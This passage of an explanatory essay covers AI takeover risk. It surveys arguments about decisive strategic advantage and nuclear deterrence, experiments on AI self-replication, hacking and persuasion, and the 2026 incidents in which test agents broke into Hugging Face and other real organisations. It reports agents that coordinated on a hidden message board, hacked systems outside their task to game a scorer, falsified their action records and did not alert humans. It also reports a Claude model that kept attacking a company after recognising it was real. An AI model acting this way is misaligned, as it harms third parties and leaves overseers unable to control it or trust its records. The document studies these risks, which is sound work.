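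The leader would also have to keep its lead. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to do this by hiding their discoveries for a few years and living on investors' money. He thought progress would speed up much more than leaks and spying would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but still took four more years to make its own.

He later found a mistake in this step and explained it in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 new ideas a year, so the company is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years to gain those 30. To stay three years ahead, the company would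 need 300 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they speed up, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of their acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the distance between them grows only slightly, and because they are both going much faster, the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for research that everyone can use.

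In the growth model, a rival stays four months behind while progress accelerates, like the second car without any wind. This may be realistic if each company's progress comes mainly from its own AIs. If most of it comes from published research, the rival will get closer.

Correcting the mistake removes the benefit that Kokotajlo expected from faster progress. When progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead needed for control falls from 30 years to three, but the company's actual lead also falls, from three years to 0.3, so the company still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

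Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of such a period would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also said that he had always imagined the company taking over the US government from within, through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. In that scenario, the company's own AIs would probably have taken over the company first.

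### Why a first strike has to be almost perfect

A country that tried to use its lead in AI to dominate nuclear-armed rivals by force would have to deal with their nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AI can't give one country complete dominance unless it undermines nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy notes that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that US conventional forces are far superior. But the United States can't force Russia to give way on the issues Russia cares about most, because pressing too hard would risk nuclear war.

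This kind of deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a country's ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. An attacker would therefore have to destroy almost all of that country's nuclear weapons at once to be safe from retaliation.

Suppose the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 0.99. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 weapons survive. If the attempts are independent, the chance that no weapon survives is

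0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

Even with 99% accuracy, the attacker would probably face retaliation. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200 targets, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

In reality the attempts would not be independent, since one good decoy design could save dozens of launchers. In the extreme case, a method with the same 99% accuracy would either work on all 200 weapons or fail on all of them. The average is still two survivors, but there is a 99% chance that none survive and a 1% chance that all 200 do. An attacker couldn't check for such a hidden flaw by trying its method on the real target, and Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to have found every Chinese weapon.

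### What AI could add

AI might help an attacker to find weapons, to stop the other side from launching them, or to shoot them down.

Submarines are the hardest to find. They can stay under water for months, where radar barely works and the sea is full of noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, pick out faint signals and direct underwater drones. But defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

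Missile launchers on lorries look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think such analysis could greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to search. The defender could respond with netting, decoys and faster lorries, most of which are cheap and don't require equally good AI.

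With a cyberattack on command systems, an attacker might not need to find the weapons. Leaders may have bunkers 700 metres underground, but they still need networks to send orders to the people who launch the missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, though the attacker still couldn't test its malware on the real system. The political scientist Alex Weisiger is more sceptical, because even a superb hacker has no reliable way into a computer with no connection to outside networks (*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

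If missile defence stopped 90% of the surviving weapons in the example above, each of the original 200 would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. The chance that none did would rise to 0.999^200 ≈ 0.82. Combining methods therefore helps a great deal, but the attacker would still face an 18% chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory.

James Fearon, another political scientist, also doubts that disarming strikes would work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues in a 2025 RAND volume that countermeasures could thwart such strikes, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

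Weisiger thinks similar limits apply to war in general. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 defeated France, but if the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army. A brilliant AI might find the best plan available, but that plan could still fail. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and nets against drones. The Aztecs adapted too, but they had to lose battles to learn about cavalry and cannons.

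These arguments are weaker if defenders have little time. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI gives one side new abilities faster than the other side can respond. A country would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile shield, but it might not notice that the rival had suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images it already had. He still expects the physical limits to remain, and thinks governments would take a long time to test such a capability and build it into their plans. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken belief that a first strike was possible might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

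### Would deterrence work on an AI?

Governments have also held back from attacking for reasons other than fear of retaliation. In the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union had little ability to strike back, some senior American officers wanted a preventive war. President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths, saying "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets" (quoted in Pimpale, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*). An AI with bad motives might not share these scruples.

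An AI might also have less to fear from retaliation. Pimpale notes that retaliation only deters attackers who care about what it would destroy, and that some terrorists and dictators care about neither their own lives nor their citizens'. An AI that had escaped its developer would have no citizens or territory, and might be running on computers in twenty countries, including the one it was attacking. Two surviving warheads might be enough to deter a president, but such an AI might accept losing a few cities and data centres.

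An AI that still depended on human industry would have a strong reason to avoid a large nuclear war, unless it expected people to shut it down anyway. Governments might also be unwilling to carry out a nuclear threat against an AI, since the bombs would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the AI. They would probably prefer to cut off its electricity or bomb individual data centres with conventional weapons, but for either they would have to know where it was running.

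Winter-Levy and Weisiger both point out that winning a war doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. These cases are a good reason to doubt that an AI could easily make billions of people obey it. They are less reassuring if the AI only wanted to stop people from switching it off, or was willing to use much more violence than the United States was.

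An AI might also be able to take control of a nuclear power from within. Cortés gave orders in Tenochtitlan for months without defeating the Aztec army, because he held the emperor captive. If an AI controlled the leaders of a nuclear-armed state, or the systems they use to command their forces, it could use that state's weapons to deter others from intervening.

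## Experiments on the abilities a takeover would need

An AI that tried to take control would start with only the abilities it had gained in training and whatever access people had given it. Researchers can test many of those abilities one at a time.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, lists abilities that could help an AI undermine human control. They include copying itself to other computers, persuading people, deceiving its overseers, recognising when it is being tested, and carrying out long plans alone. An AI would also have to be inclined to use these abilities against people, and somebody would have to deploy it where it could do serious harm. Most experiments leave those two conditions aside and measure how often an AI succeeds at what researchers tell it to do.

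### Copying itself to other computers

An AI that can copy itself is hard to switch off, because people have to find every copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models for this ability. Success on its tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). But the tests score skills such as obtaining computers and copying files as separate tasks, so a model doesn't have to do them all in a row. AISI also reported that no model had tried to copy itself spontaneously.

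Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They put an AI agent on one computer and told it to break into another, which ran a website with a security flaw. Working without help, the agent had to find the flaw, copy over a language model along with the software and instructions the model needed to act, and get the copy working.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both copied a smaller open model because they had no access to their own files. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82.

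In a longer test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. The model broke into a computer in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a computer in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Anthropic's models improved enormously within nine months, mostly at the later steps:

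| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the target | Copied the model across | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

The conditions were easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the instructions named the computer to attack. The targets also had the expensive chips that a language model needs, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable computers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

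If an AI did find them, it could spread quickly. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. But nobody was looking for the copies in this experiment, so it is poor evidence about how long they would survive once people started looking.

### Breaking into a company's network

AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which Digital Today reports would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

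By May, a newer version of Mythos had finished 6 of 10. In about 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives these May figures but marks them as unconfirmed.

Ten attempts are too few to measure progress precisely. If both versions of Mythos had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their scores would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The results are much clearer evidence that AI systems can now sometimes complete a long attack without help.

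That is a recent change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models available by the end of January. On one set of security challenges, the models consistently failed those that needed long-term planning or difficult analysis of unfamiliar software, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. In April, GPT-5.5 completed an analysis task of this kind in about ten minutes, when it might take a human expert 12 hours. The comparison isn't precise because the models and tests were different, but the earlier models' weaknesses were a poor guide to what the best models could do in the spring.

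OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, went further by finding several unknown flaws in well-protected software and combining them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. An outside company, Irregular, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top category.

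### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026, AISI published a simulation that measured what Astra would do as well as what it could do. Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches targets indirectly by tampering with software they rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off.

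However, in the safety document it published with Astra, OpenAI says its own tests show that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits it is given. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings. But the same document describes tests by outsiders, which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises. In those tests, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without getting it.

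Both sets of results could be right. An ordinary programming task may give a model little reason to attack anyone, so a model could behave better on most tasks and worse when an attack would help it finish. OpenAI also warns that models sometimes recognise a test, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Bad behaviour towards a simulated victim is also hard to interpret, because the model may have realised that nobody would be hurt. However, agents in another AISI test took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

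### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations, that compared AI with several kinds of trained people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

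The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public and about 13 for the AI systems. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

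The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Debaters who had spent eight hours training against an AI lost to it by 4.1 points, but the AI did no better than they did when it had to write as briefly and slowly as them.

In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

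These results make it hard to argue that human experts are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because few people think that giving to a children's charity is against theirs. If an AI asked an engineer for passwords, a flood of facts might make the engineer more suspicious. The AI's advantage seems more useful for winning a public argument, such as one over whether to restrict AI, especially as it could talk to millions of people at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI with bad motives could influence the people whose job is to check it.

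### Working alone for long periods

Taking control would probably require an AI to pursue a plan for weeks or months. METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring this ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later changed its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

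By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR can't reliably measure longer horizons, so it might be hard to distinguish a model that could work alone for a month from one that could work alone for two days.

A 50% success rate is also low for a plan in which failure would be disastrous for the AI. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of 16 hours and makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate. Its chance of finishing a task that takes a person 160 hours, or about a working month, is

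0.5^(160 ÷ 16) = 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%.

For a 90% chance of success, a task could take no more than about two and a half hours. An AI that noticed and corrected its mistakes would do better on long tasks than this calculation implies. It could also run a thousand copies of itself, which would give about a 62% chance that at least one finished the 160-hour task. This approach would work well for a mathematical proof but badly for a secret plot, because people would have many chances to notice the hundreds of failed attempts.

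### How strong the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three reviewers independently scored each study on whether it really measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

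They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight:

- acting independently towards goals
- persuasion
- strategic deception
- resisting shutdown
- exploiting flaws in the way training rewards the AI
- learning a goal that matches the intended one only during training

They rated self-replication "speculative", because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. They rated situational awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", because models failed the tests in the best study.

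Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control as weakly plausible overall. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean loss of control is unlikely. A stricter scorer would have rated most of the properties speculative, while a more generous one would have rated deception and independent action highly plausible.

None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. This weakness may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous abilities. For example, testing whether people could stop a self-copying AI on the internet would require releasing one.

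The review came out in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the latest work on replication, hacking and persuasion. Under the review's scoring rules, the experiment by Air and colleagues would probably shift the evidence on replication towards "weakly plausible", but a higher rating is unlikely because the experiment's targets were so poorly defended.

The finding on situational awareness also looks dated. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), described behaviour that undermines human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Its examples include models that recognise tests. Uuk and colleagues object that a model may recognise a test only because it saw similar questions in training. This objection is relevant to whether the model understands its situation,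 but it matters less for safety, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could be dangerous however it recognises one.

Test scores can be too high or too low. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat, so a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Some models have also scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

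### What has changed since February 2026

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that models couldn't reliably complete some key steps in self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. Three months later, the agents that Air and colleagues tested didn't need to pass such checks, because they broke into computers instead of renting them. This makes the February statement less reassuring, though it may still be true.

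The February report also called long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible". That may still be true, since METR's figure of 16 hours is far short of the months that a takeover might require. But if long-term operation had become feasible, METR's current tasks couldn't show it.

Its broadest claim was that AI systems at the time couldn't use all the necessary abilities together, over long periods and in the real world. Air et al. and AISI have since shown AIs combining several skills in one task, but on targets researchers had prepared. None of these experiments required an AI to break into computers, win people over and hide from investigators at the same time.

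### From separate abilities to a takeover

Suppose a takeover requires five abilities, and an AI succeeds at each in 60% of tests. It is tempting to multiply:

0.6^5 ≈ 8%.

This is right only if success at one has no bearing on success at the others. With these five scores, the chance of complete success could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. It is zero if the AI always fails at least one, and 60% if it succeeds at all five on the same occasions. With scores of 90%, the chance could still be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

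The true figure may be higher than multiplication gives, because a more capable model tends to be better at many things, and success at one step can make the next one easier. An AI that breaks into a bank, for example, can then pay for computers. But an AI that tries to do everything at once gives people more chances to catch it, and getting caught at one step could ruin all the others. Tests of separate abilities leave out this risk. In the persuasion experiments, for instance, the AI systems didn't have to hide a break-in while they talked.

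A capable model can also get a low overall score because of a single weak step. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target computer in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Testing only the break-in would have greatly overestimated the model. But anyone who looked only at the final score might have been surprised when a model released nine months later succeeded in 29 of 36 runs.

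A small improvement in reliability can double the success rate of a long plan. AISI's network attack, for example, has 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, completing 3 in 10 attempts would require about 96% success at each step (0.96^32 ≈ 0.27), and completing 6 in 10 would require about 98%.

Uuk and colleagues do not combine their eight ratings into a single estimate. Nobody knows whether the eight properties together would be enough for a loss of control, and there is no tested model of how they interact.

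### When people supply the missing ability

An AI may not need every ability itself. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success at each of four independent steps but only a 5% chance at the fifth, passing an identity check. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If it also has a 30% chance of finding a human accomplice who can pass the check for it, its chance at that step rises to about 34%. Its overall chance rises to about 22%, nearly seven times what it was, even though the AI is no more capable.

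The accomplice might be easy to find. Karnofsky suggested that AIs could pay people or offer them a good position under the new rulers, and the persuasion results suggest AIs could at least make their case well. Some people might help without being asked. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention people who want to cause harm, believe AI should be free of human control, or have become emotionally attached to an AI. There is little evidence about how many such people exist or whether they would be in a position to help.

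People could also start the process themselves. Air and colleagues think criminals and government-backed hackers have reasons to release self-copying AI. The model that spread from Canada to India is free to download, and the chip it needs costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. Developers can train a model to refuse requests to copy itself, but anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to comply.

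Relying on people would be risky for the AI. An accomplice might go to the police, demand more money or make a careless mistake. A plot with many human helpers would also be easier to infiltrate than one involving only copies of the same AI.

Air and colleagues gave their agents a target, suitable software and clear instructions, so the results probably overstate what an AI could do alone. But a human accomplice could provide all three, and the results would then be a more realistic guide to what the AI could do.

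## What happened when AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026

In the self-copying experiments, researchers told the agents which targets to attack. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days in July attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

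Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the three researchers examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

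### Two months of warnings

The trouble began on 12 May, during ordinary training, when an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a request in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

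A month later, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

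Agents were back on the internet within hours, and by the end of 8 July they had set up a new board.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Some tasks seem to be impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with enough computing time to work for days. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

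About 1,200 of the agents found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Most had started looking for ways to cheat after getting an impossible task. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

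On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to help. By the afternoon, one of them was running its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. They copied private data and source code.

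About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that were active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined in.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass their test. They had already worked out how to calculate their flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags and fail them for cheating. Many thought Hugging Face might hold data showing how the scorer worked.

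Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Many gave several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers.

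Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely because they wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways more often as training went on. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could solve the tasks, while the agents were trying to get a pass mark by any method that worked. This is a clear failure of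 intent alignment, but trying to get a pass mark is very different from trying to control people.

### How the copies worked together

The agents cooperated without settling the question of trust that Karnofsky's reader had raised. For most of the attack, anyone on the board could post under any name. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically only on 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another, and at least 19 did so. However, nearly all the agents were copies of one model and had similar tasks, which made cooperation easy, so this is weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would trust each other as readily.

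They also divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Agents could veto each other's plans or ask each other to wait, though this didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

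Some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. Several agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks, after others argued that the results could help hundreds of agents. One hesitated because it still had a very large budget left, but eventually agreed to end its run early. These agents did not put staying switched on above everything else, although many believed they had already lost their chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

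### What they held back from

Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join the attack. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed it seems to have obeyed.

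But no agent tried to tell a human what was going on. Wijk and colleagues searched all their records and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, all apparently small tests. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer they imagined. The investigators found little sign of agents trying to fool people, although some gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions.

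The two accounts seem to conflict on how well this worked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the records OpenAI gave them. The accounts may describe different sets of records, but the apparent conflict matters to anyone who plans to keep AIs under control by reading records of what they did.

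### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face noticed first, with the help of an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. The company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after they first got confidential data from its servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

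Hugging Face also used AI to work out what had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model running on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. At that point it didn't know whose AI had attacked it.

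OpenAI didn't know either. On 19 July, it received an alert about agents breaking into more of its own systems, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

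People therefore regained control within hours once they understood that something was wrong. But they didn't understand this until eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet, and more than three weeks after the alert in June.

Luck also seems to have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. This can't have been a deliberate response to the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it yet.

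Stopping agents didn't remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory and used it to become administrators again. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the original family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

### Anthropic's three breaches

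OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents. The models were taking hacking tests run with a partner, Irregular. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

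The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one in its test. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of company data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
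- **An internal test model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic describes no cooperation between the runs. The models didn't need much skill, since they got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords. The earliest incident was in April, but nobody identified any of the incidents until 24 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began the review. The site's security system had removed the malicious package, but the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

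Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. That explanation is reasonable for most of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, since a false belief about the internet doesn't explain why a model would continue after working out the truth. In two of the four runs, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

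Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often the models misbehave when they can, because most of the runs may never have given them an opportunity to attack a real system.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests targeted real people and organisations. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters for hacking requests switched off, took the other two.

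AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. According to a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm. Some of the agents were clearly willing to act, so the attempts may have failed because the agents lacked the ability or because their targets' defences stopped them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw signs of new and possibly deceptive behaviour that was more serious than it had expected.

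Another tester reported cases the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that some of the attempts in the two disclosures succeeded.

### Early steps towards losing control, or ordinary security failures?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents chose their own target, shared discoveries, worked for days and got past a real company's defences. They combined more takeover abilities in the real world than any of the experiments on those abilities did, but they didn't show all the abilities a takeover would need.

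The attack also weakens the argument that people would notice a takeover attempt in time. These agents made little effort to hide from people and described their cheating openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI still missed what was happening for days. A group trying to hide would presumably have been harder to catch.

On the other hand, OpenAI had left out many of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. It later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for, and some come from preliminary experiments.

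Even a hundredfold improvement might not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Suppose it runs 10,000, and each independently has a 1% chance of starting an attack. An attack is then practically certain. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the probability that at least one agent starts an attack is still

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If the agents can talk to each other, one misbehaving agent may be enough to lead the others past their limits. Properly isolating them would therefore help in a way that improving each agent's behaviour doesn't.

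The agents' aims are the best reason to regard these cases as security failures. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When some of the OpenAI agents lost access to Hugging Face, they just waited or told the others that the route was closed. An AI trying to take control would have to survive after people discovered it, and these agents were never seriously tested on that. Overpowering everyone who might respond would also be far harder than breaking into one company.

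The agents' modest aims shouldn't reassure developers much, though. The agents sought stolen credentials, administrator access and help from other agents because these were useful for passing a test. Bales and Thorstad are right that an AI can find power useful without wanting to dominate people. But these agents still took power that belonged to other people, and hardly any stopped when they recognised that they shouldn't be taking it.

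### What the known cases leave out

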